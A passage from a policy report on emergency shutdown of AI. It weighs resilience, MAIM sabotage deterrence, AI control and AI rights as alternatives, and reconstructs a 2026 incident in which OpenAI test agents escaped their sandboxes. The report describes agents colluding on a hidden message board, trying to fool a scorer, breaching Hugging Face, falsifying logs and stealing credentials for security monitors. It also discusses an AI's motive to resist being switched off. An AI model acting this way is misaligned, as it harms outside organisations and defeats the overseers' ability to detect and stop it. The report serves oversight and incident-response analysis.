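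MIRI also argues that a single cautious developer cannot solve the problem by shutting down its own system, because other developers may continue. The longer governments wait, the more heavily hospitals, banks and other services will depend on AI, and the more disruptive any shutdown will be.

Someone who expects a gradual takeoff with many visible failures can accept the incentive argument and still prefer to keep developing AI, using emergency shutdown to contain each failure and learn from it. That strategy requires recognising the last system that people can still stop, and nobody knows how to do that. A government that wanted to be sure of halting in time would therefore have to halt while the available systems still seemed controllable, when a halt would be hardest to justify to voters.

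## The case that other safeguards can do the work

Shutdown is not necessary if something else could end the acute risk period. Four alternatives have serious advocates: a society that can absorb attacks, states that deter each other from racing, AI trustworthy enough to take over the protective work, and laws that give AI systems more to gain from peace than from a fight. Their advocates mostly present them as alternatives to restricting AI development, and say less about whether anyone would still need to switch off a dangerous system.

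### Making society harder to hurt

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing indefinitely, but they argue that capability becomes dangerous only when it turns into power, the ability to change the world, and that people can prevent this by limiting what a system can access.

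Most of the defences Narayanan and Kapoor propose are outside the model, at the points where an attack would do damage. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so training a model to refuse such requests will either block honest users or miss the fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and control access to dangerous materials. They expect the same defences to protect against a misaligned AI.

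Their approach still includes switching systems off. They recommend circuit breakers, which automatically stop a system when it passes a safety limit, and fail-safes, which return a faulty system to a safe state. They also say that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign".

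One argument for considering catastrophic misalignment speculative is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a badly designed system should fail early. But OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had given it a job. Even an early failure can hurt outsiders, and the amount of harm depends on how soon someone stops the system.

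Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open-weight models. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls an intervention more "extraordinary" if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. MIRI's draft treaty would clearly do the first two. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act could be issued only after an incident and would apply to the company whose system was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections therefore apply much more strongly to a halt than to emergency shutdown.

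Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions gain much time. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the core techniques of AI are well known, and they think a determined state can match the frontier within months. MIRI's researchers would reply that advanced chips are a bottleneck too. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions gain only months, governments should use that time to strengthen defences.

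Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to go smoothly. When internet worms first appeared, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they think AI might give attackers an advantage again for a time, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. They concede that governments have done little so far, since resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

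Attackers may keep the advantage in some fields. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree with Barnett and Scher about biological weapons and make the same point about attacks on infrastructure. Utilities often run old equipment that is hard to patch.

Even good defences can fail if an attacker can try many times. Suppose an attack has to get past four independent safeguards, each of which stops 80% of attempts. Only 0.16% of attempts will succeed, but if an AI system makes a thousand attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. If somebody shuts the system down after a hundred attempts, the chance is about 15%. The safeguards and the shutdown multiply each other's effect, because the safeguards lower the success rate and the shutdown lowers the number of attempts.

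### Defending infrastructure against a superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is useful to plan for a superintelligence far more capable than people working with AI. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, have asked whether defences could hold against one anyway. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they start from the limits that mathematics and physics place on any attacker, however intelligent.

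In one illustration, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt encryption that should resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. If the key stays secret, no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the encrypted text.

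That guarantee covers only the contents of the message. An electricity grid also has to accept commands and act on them, and an attacker who steals the key or deceives an operator does not need to break the code. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several people to approve sensitive actions, so that an AI would have to persuade all of them without anyone raising the alarm. Disconnecting equipment from the internet also helps, but human attackers have already overcome it. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control computers were offline.

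Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their view a hypothesis and do not claim that perfect defence is possible. They expect good safeguards to slow an attacker down and increase the chance of detection, which gives people time to respond. The obvious response to an AI that keeps attacking is to cut off the computers it runs on, so their plan works best alongside a shutdown capability.

Another RAND researcher, Jackson (2026), considers less extreme dangers in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He argues that damaging AI incidents may become a normal part of life. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because failures combine in unforeseen ways and leave little time to react. Jackson thinks a country that limits the damage from such accidents could gain more from AI in the long run than a country that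 developed it first.

This is a good argument for investing in recovery, but Jackson's scenarios lie between great abundance and extinction. A country can learn from an accident that costs billions of dollars if it survives. Resilience could replace shutdown for many recoverable harms, such as an office agent deleting files that the company has backed up, but it is much harder to show that resilience could replace shutdown for irreversible harms.

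### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang place more weight on rivalry between states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

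If a state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone may suffer. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to attack the project before it succeeds. If both sides know this, neither should risk an all-out race.

The threat has several levels. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies four kinds of attack in the proposal, shown here with the main difficulty of each.

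| Step | Example | What it stops | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Tampering with a training run | One project, for a time | The victim may think it was an ordinary fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling | One site, until engineers repair it | The victim may retaliate |
| Physical attack | Missile strikes on data centres | The hardware at those sites | It could start a war |
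| Broader hostilities | Threats to targets unrelated to AI | Nothing directly; it puts pressure on leaders | The war could spread |

As MIRI explains, starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether that step is enough. The first three steps are meant to stop the AI project itself, while the fourth is meant to make the consequences of continuing too severe for the rival to accept.

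Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to maintain this balance deliberately. Each side should make clear how it would escalate, and both should build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections could help states distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial work.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a developer's adversaries have the ability to shut its project down. Spies detect the project, foreign leaders decide whether to stop it, and hackers or missiles disable the hardware. Keeping the project stopped depends on the threat of another attack. If MAIM worked, it would show that a state could manage without a treaty or a domestic kill switch law, but it would also support the claim that somebody has to be able to stop dangerous AI.

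### Why the sabotage threat might fail

Critics of MAIM focus on whether states could see what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellites can spot a data centre but not an algorithm that makes the same chips far more productive.

False alarms matter as much as missed projects. Suppose that one in twenty of the projects a state investigates is dangerous, and that its spies recognise 90% of the dangerous projects but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. A state that attacks after every alarm will then hit a harmless project about two times in three.

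Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. AI also improves in many small steps, so there is no obvious moment to attack. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misunderstanding could start a war.

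He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual Assured Destruction kept the peace because neither side could escape retaliation by destroying the other's weapons in a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it, so the sensible response is to make the temptation less dangerous. This is a reasonable defence of planning for sabotage, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would succeed.

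Several things have to go right for deterrence to succeed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the argument's first premise about a 70% chance of being true. The doubt is partly that Chinese leaders may find the idea of a decisive advantage from AI too futuristic. A second premise is that China would then sabotage American projects. If there were three such premises, and each had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the argument would have a 34% chance of holding. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that various assumptions have to hold for the plan to be both necessary and sufficient.

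Mazarr instead proposes that each country keep up with the other's AI progress, invest heavily in resilience, and promise not to attack the other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers a similar plan that would not restrict the pace of AI.

Both plans would protect the AI industry from attack. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, hardening it, and adding spare capacity. These measures would make sabotage less tempting, but they would make an emergency shutdown harder, since inspectors could not easily find hidden sites and a system might keep running on the spare capacity. A government that followed his advice would need its own reliable way to stop each site, one that foreign attackers could not use. MIRI rejects a world of mutual sabotage partly because countries might still build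 a misaligned system.

### Using a trusted AI to end the danger

In MIRI's 2017 sequence, a limited AGI would produce the technology that ended the acute risk period. Yudkowsky calls such a step a pivotal act, an action that makes a large positive difference to the very long-term future. His best-known example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI mostly runs. He uses it to show how powerful an AI would have to be and does not recommend it as a plan.

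The example is a worldwide shutdown, carried out by one project without anyone's permission. Other pivotal acts would not involve shutting anything down. For instance, an AI might help scientists make people much more intelligent, so that those people could solve alignment themselves. But that could take decades, and other developers might build a dangerous system in the meantime.

In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised plans for a "pivotal act", such as one company stopping all its competitors by force. Such a plan gives the competitors and their governments good reason to fear the company and hurry their own projects, so it makes the race worse long before the company can carry it out. It also makes cooperation on safety harder, because nobody wants to help a company that may later use its advantage against them.

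Critch preferred a process in which many institutions share the work. A company that had discovered a danger could demonstrate it publicly, and governments could then regulate the hardware. Defenders of pivotal acts reply that governments often ignore warnings, noting that the COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on risky experiments with viruses. If they are right, Critch's process may be too slow, but a secret plan would still provoke the reaction he describes as soon as it leaked.

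Developers now usually describe a more modest plan, in which AI would do much of the research needed to make later AI safe. In 2023, for example, OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The company disbanded the team in 2024, but the idea remains influential because AI can work much faster than people and developers can run many copies of it.

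Developers first have to know that they can trust the model doing the research. One approach, AI control, assumes that a capable model might be working against its developers. A weaker model that they trust more checks the capable model's work and passes suspicious cases to people. This can catch a dangerous action, but to prevent a failure, developers must also be able to block the action, withdraw the capable model's access or shut it down.

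Research is especially hard to check. Suppose a misaligned model designed a faulty safety test and its developers discovered the problem a year later. Shutting down the model would leave the test in use, along with any newer models that had passed it. The developers would also need records of which decisions had relied on the model's work, and a way to return to an earlier version.

Handing the job to AI systems might eventually make shutdown by humans obsolete. The essay *Option control* discusses the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If the hypothesis is true, people may have to let trusted AI systems detect dangerous ones and switch them off. The ability to shut systems down would still exist, but humans would no longer operate it. If Vermeer and Heitzenrater are right about the limits on an attacker,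 people might be able to do more of this work themselves.

### Giving AI systems a reason to cooperate

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the threat of being switched off could itself give a powerful AI a reason to attack. Under present law an AI system is property, so its owner may shut it down or retrain it at any time. If that happened, an AI with goals of its own would lose everything it was working for, and people who understood its motive to attack would have reason to act first.

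Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking even though both would prefer peace. The numbers in the table are illustrative, not theirs. Each cell gives the result for humans first and for the AI second.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans shut AI down or retrain it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

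If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If humans attack it, it gets 1 by also attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, when peace would have given them 3 each.

Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by giving suitable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People and AI systems could then trade, and the prospect of further trade would give both sides a reason to stay at peace. Salib and Goldstein think a simple right not to be switched off would be less effective, since people would gain little from respecting it and AI systems would have no reason to trust them to do so.

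If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 7 for each side, an AI that expected humans to keep the peace would get 7 by cooperating and 5 by attacking. If it expected humans to attack, it would still do better by attacking first. With these numbers, the AI should cooperate as long as it believes the chance of a human attack is below two-thirds, so humans would have to offer it generous rights and also convince it that they would honor them.

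A law that let an official switch off any AI at will would raise an AI's estimate of its chance of being attacked. A law that allowed shutdown only after specified conduct, with a review afterwards, would raise it less, because a well-behaved AI would have little to fear. This narrower law is compatible with most of what Salib and Goldstein want.

The main weakness is that trade may not stay valuable enough. A very capable AI might do everything people do at lower cost, and it could use their land and energy for its own goals. The theory of comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but it does not show that trade is better than theft. If a successful attack gave the AI 20 in the example instead of 5, it would not cooperate even for a peace payoff of 7.

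Property rights could also make a hostile AI more dangerous. It could save money, rent computers in its own name and pay people to help it, all of which containment is supposed to prevent. A court would also have to decide whether a thousand copies of one model were one owner or a thousand. Like the argument about avoiding shutdown, the case for property rights assumes an AI that pursues its goals consistently.

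Salib and Goldstein's proposal would work best in a middle period, when AI systems can fight but still gain a great deal from people. The proposal would probably still need enforcement. Courts can make contracts between humans credible because they can seize property or order an arrest, and a court dealing with an AI would need some comparable way to stop it.

### When one agent starts attacking

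Suppose an agent running on rented servers abroad begins breaking into electricity companies' control systems. Each approach would give the companies only some of the help they need.

| Approach | What it offers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Companies can isolate equipment and run it by hand | A way to cut the agent off before it finds a weaker company |
| MAIM | Other states can threaten the country where the servers are | Proof of who is responsible, and something milder than an attack |
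| Trusted AI | Trusted systems can find and trace the agent quickly | Authority and access to stop a system that someone else runs |
| Legal rights | The companies can sue the agent, which may stop to protect its property | A way to enforce the court's decision |

Resilience comes closest to making shutdown unnecessary, because companies can protect themselves without knowing who runs the agent. If every company could block the agent indefinitely and quickly repair any damage, nobody would have to shut it down. But very few industries are that well protected, and the agent needs to find only one weak company.

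MAIM could make a rogue AI emergency worse. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to find out who or what was responsible. A state that expected sabotage from its rivals might mistake a rogue agent for a rival's weapon and retaliate against a government that was also trying to stop the agent.

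None of the four approaches requires a worldwide halt to deal with this agent. If resilience or trusted AI could also protect against the much stronger systems that may come later, the case for MIRI's off switch would be considerably weaker. People would still need to be able to stop individual systems while those protections were being built, and probably afterwards to deal with attacks that got through them.

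RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes, as Bostrom and MIRI do, that the tools for a crisis must exist beforehand. In the electricity example, the company renting out the servers would need to decide in advance whose warning to accept, and its night staff would need permission to disconnect a paying customer.

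## Can people detect, decide and act in time?

OpenAI took more than eight days to raise an alarm after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and another five and a half hours to begin stopping them. It later published a timeline accurate to the minute, so anyone can check this case against the response-time condition, which requires detection, decision and execution together to take less time than a system needs to get beyond reach.

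### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI gave them ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. The agents ran in sandboxes that should have cut them off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI explains in its 26 August technical report that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

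OpenAI also invited two staff members from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs events from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. An unreleased research model, trained to be unusually persistent, powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, powered the rest.

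Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The real scorer did not check this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

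The agents organised themselves much faster than people could have. More than 50 joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly took part. One agent paused after writing that it should not harm outside systems, then went ahead when another agent posted permission with a six-minute deadline. A few others refused to take part.

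Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its live systems and copied four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI stopped them. Activity had already dropped by the morning of 12 July, partly because many agents' runs had ended, including those of every coordinator that Wijk and colleagues could identify. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

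### What failed in detection

OpenAI had signs of trouble before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

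By 4 July the agents had crashed the internal service by overloading it. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were back on the internet. The leaders of the response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although the team in May had seen some of them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

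OpenAI did not run AI monitors on these tests, although they were the detector most likely to have caught the agents. It already used such monitors to read the written reasoning of models in many training runs and of most of its internal coding agents. The agents in these tests often wrote openly in their reasoning about breaking the rules, so there would have been plenty of evidence for a monitor to detect.

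According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company detected the attack first, using AI tools that sort real threats from routine security alerts. It then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Commercial models had refused to help because their safety filters treated a defender studying an attack like an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. At that point it still did not know whose model had attacked it.

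OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's own network. Responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and contacted the company again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

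OpenAI's own monitoring therefore never caught the attack on Hugging Face. It caught a later attack on OpenAI, and the investigation led back to the earlier one. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its responsibility much later or not at all.

### Incidents that came to light afterwards

A breach in Australia went unnoticed for far longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents that the government tabled in parliament.

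| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
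| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

By September there was presumably no agent left to stop, but somebody else could still have used the flaw in the portal. Detection took the longest, but OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before telling anyone. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

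OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its old records after the Hugging Face attack. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon promised OpenAI would notify those affected immediately in future. Faster notification would help victims repair their systems sooner, but it would not help OpenAI notice a breach while the agent was still running.

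Outsiders also depend on a developer's willingness to disclose incidents. In another incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had written about it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff.

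OpenAI was quicker to disclose a later case. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. Within days, OpenAI disclosed the incident and paused more of its work. The agent had got out two months after the July attack, even though OpenAI had already tightened its controls.

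### OpenAI's new procedures

Since August, OpenAI has required reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools. For models in the class of Astra, OpenAI's next, more capable system, the requirement also covers everyday use with tools.

When a monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alarms page somebody at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes from receiving the page to rule out a false alarm, and if they can't, they pause the activity. This rule reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

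Other parts of the plan were unfinished when OpenAI published it. Engineers were building a tool that could find and halt every test of a given kind across the company, and a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page. OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, and did not see the company's report before publication. OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. The monitor may still miss attacks its designers have not studied. A fair test would use incidents the designers had never seen and count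 false alarms too.

A monitor also needs an accurate record of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had inserted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although every example was a small and obvious trial. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different logs. More reassuringly, the agents did not seem interested in falsifying their written reasoning, which is an important part of what the monitors examine.

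### The response time in hours

The table applies the condition to the attack on Hugging Face. The clock starts at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when Hugging Face's systems first disclosed confidential information to an agent, and stops when OpenAI's responders began ending the test runs. The middle column keeps the real alarm but applies the new time limits. The last column assumes OpenAI's claim about its monitor is true.

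| | What happened | Real alarm, new time limits | New monitor, if OpenAI's claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 199 h 25 min | 199 h 25 min | Page sent more than 24 h before the breach |
| Decision, up to the first stop | 5 h 34 min | Up to 1 h | Up to 30 min |
| Runs begin to stop | 204 h 59 min after the breach | About 200 h 25 min after the breach | More than 23 h 30 min before the breach |

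Detection took 97% of the response time. Faster decisions alone would have shortened the response by only about 2%, whereas a monitor that worked as OpenAI claims would have prevented the breach. Most of the benefit of the new procedures therefore depends on the monitor, which nobody has tested independently.

Detection time also depends on where the count starts. The agents broke into another outside organisation's application at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before they reached Hugging Face. Counted from then, detection took more than ten days. A page sent 24 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come about 20 hours too late to prevent the earlier break-in.

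The 97% figure understates the importance of the staff's decisions because it leaves out the two weeks before the breach. On 27 June, at the start of those two weeks, OpenAI's tools raised an alarm about the same kind of test, and people chose to let the run continue. A pause then might have led them to the message board and prevented the whole attack.

The five and a half hours after the alarm on 19 July were also long enough for agents to steal access tokens and use them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring. They did this two hours and forty minutes after the alarm, and the new rule would have required a pause before then.

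How quickly OpenAI acted depends on what it was trying to stop. It blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, within about a day of the first stop. It reported shutting down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Removing the model took about ten days, longer than it had taken to raise the alarm.

This slow response did not lead to disaster because the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not heading for a point of no return, and most of them ran only for a limited time. The same response would have failed against a system that needed only three days to copy itself beyond OpenAI's reach. Even a one-hour response would be too slow for some harms. The agents posted Hugging Face's live credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure, though they took more than eleven hours to run commands on its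 servers. Stopping them within an hour of the breach would have prevented the commands but not the theft of the credentials.

### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

A computer can decide within seconds whether to halt a run. The main objection is that many of its alarms will be false, because dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a company carries out 100,000 agent runs a day, ten of them dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless runs. That makes about 109 alarms a day, about 100 of them false.

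If each alarm took a person half an hour to check, the company would need about 55 hours of staff time a day. People who see eleven false alarms for every real one may also begin to dismiss alarms too quickly. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more dangerous runs.

For tests and training inside a company, automatic pausing still looks like the better choice. A pause wastes some computing time, but staff can resume the test after checking. In the example, a hundred false alarms would delay 0.1% of the day's runs. People would still decide whether to restart each run, but it would already have stopped, so a slow decision would be harmless. OpenAI's plan to end tests when nobody responds is a step in this direction.

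Automatic shutdown is harder to justify for a model in public use. A false alarm could cut off a hospital or a bank, and anyone who learned what set off the monitor could cause an outage on purpose. An operator could limit the damage by automatically suspending only one account or capability and leaving people to decide on a full shutdown. Waiting for that decision would be too slow if the system could do irreversible harm within minutes, but an operator that believed its system could do this should not offer it to the public.

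Automation also makes it more important to protect the monitor. In July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security sensors. Wijk and colleagues later had so many records to analyse that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An automatic switch needs a monitor that the monitored agents cannot reach, preferably one built on a different model.

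### How short could the available time become?

People had days to respond to the July agents. More capable agents might do the same damage in an hour. Faster AI research would also give companies and governments less time to learn from one emergency before a stronger model arrived. The argument that a takeoff would happen too fast for any response to work depends heavily on how much research can speed up.

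The usual route to such a speed-up is a software intelligence explosion, a version of I. J. Good's idea that relies on better algorithms and needs no new chip factories. Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, measure the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research by *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort to date doubles.

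Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before it. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1 and slows if it is less. The table shows the effect of *r* over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times more efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
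|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | About 3 months |

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a wide range on either side. They thought that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

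Their critics doubt that research effort would grow in step with software. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, extra research labour could make up for scarce chips, which would allow an explosion, but this was not the case in a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The historical data are inconclusive, partly because no company has yet had a research workforce made up of AI.

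Developers' own measurements show automation rising quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. A larger share does not necessarily mean faster progress, because the remaining human tasks may set the pace. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining, which in this report's terms would mean that each improvement still does too little to bring about the next.

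Some tentative extrapolations point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's account of a September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. If that happened, the present finding about feedback would be a poor guide to what came next, because the feedback would depend on a much more capable workforce.

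These estimates imply that safety margins measured in calendar time could shrink, though none implies a takeoff within days. Suppose a government wants six months between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the arrival of a model that could use it to cause a catastrophe. Those six months would shrink to two if three years of progress took one year, and to about 18 days if ten years of progress did. OpenAI's one-hour limits would still be useful at that pace, but a legislature or a treaty council could hardly meet in time.

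There may also be few chances to learn. An investigator of the July attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Acting on capability before any harm occurs

The main reply to fast takeoff is to stop earlier. A developer or government can specify a dangerous ability in advance and commit to pausing, or to adding safeguards, as soon as tests find it. An official using the AI Kill Switch Act would have to wait for an incident, but a capability threshold can trigger a response while the model is still in the laboratory. For the response-time condition, this means people can start responding before the system's first harmful act.

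OpenAI's rule is a mild version of this, requiring monitoring once a model reaches the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. A stricter commitment would require training to stop. Developers can also set thresholds for behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind the attack, it found that attempts to probe and exploit the training environment had become more common during one run. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which encouraged more of them. A limit on how often they occurred might have stopped the training before the July tests began. OpenAI now says it will set thresholds for intervening during training.

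Testing for a dangerous ability can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do. In preliminary experiments, it found that the safeguards on its public products made attacks on outside infrastructure over 100 times less likely. If testers left those safeguards on, they would measure the safeguards as well as the model. They therefore need stronger containment during a test than the model will have after release, and they have to build it before they know how capable the model is.

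The test must also allow a dangerous model to reach the threshold score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. If those 198 tasks are all impossible, a model that doesn't cheat cannot score above 78%. A threshold of 80% would then never trigger for such a model, however dangerous it became.

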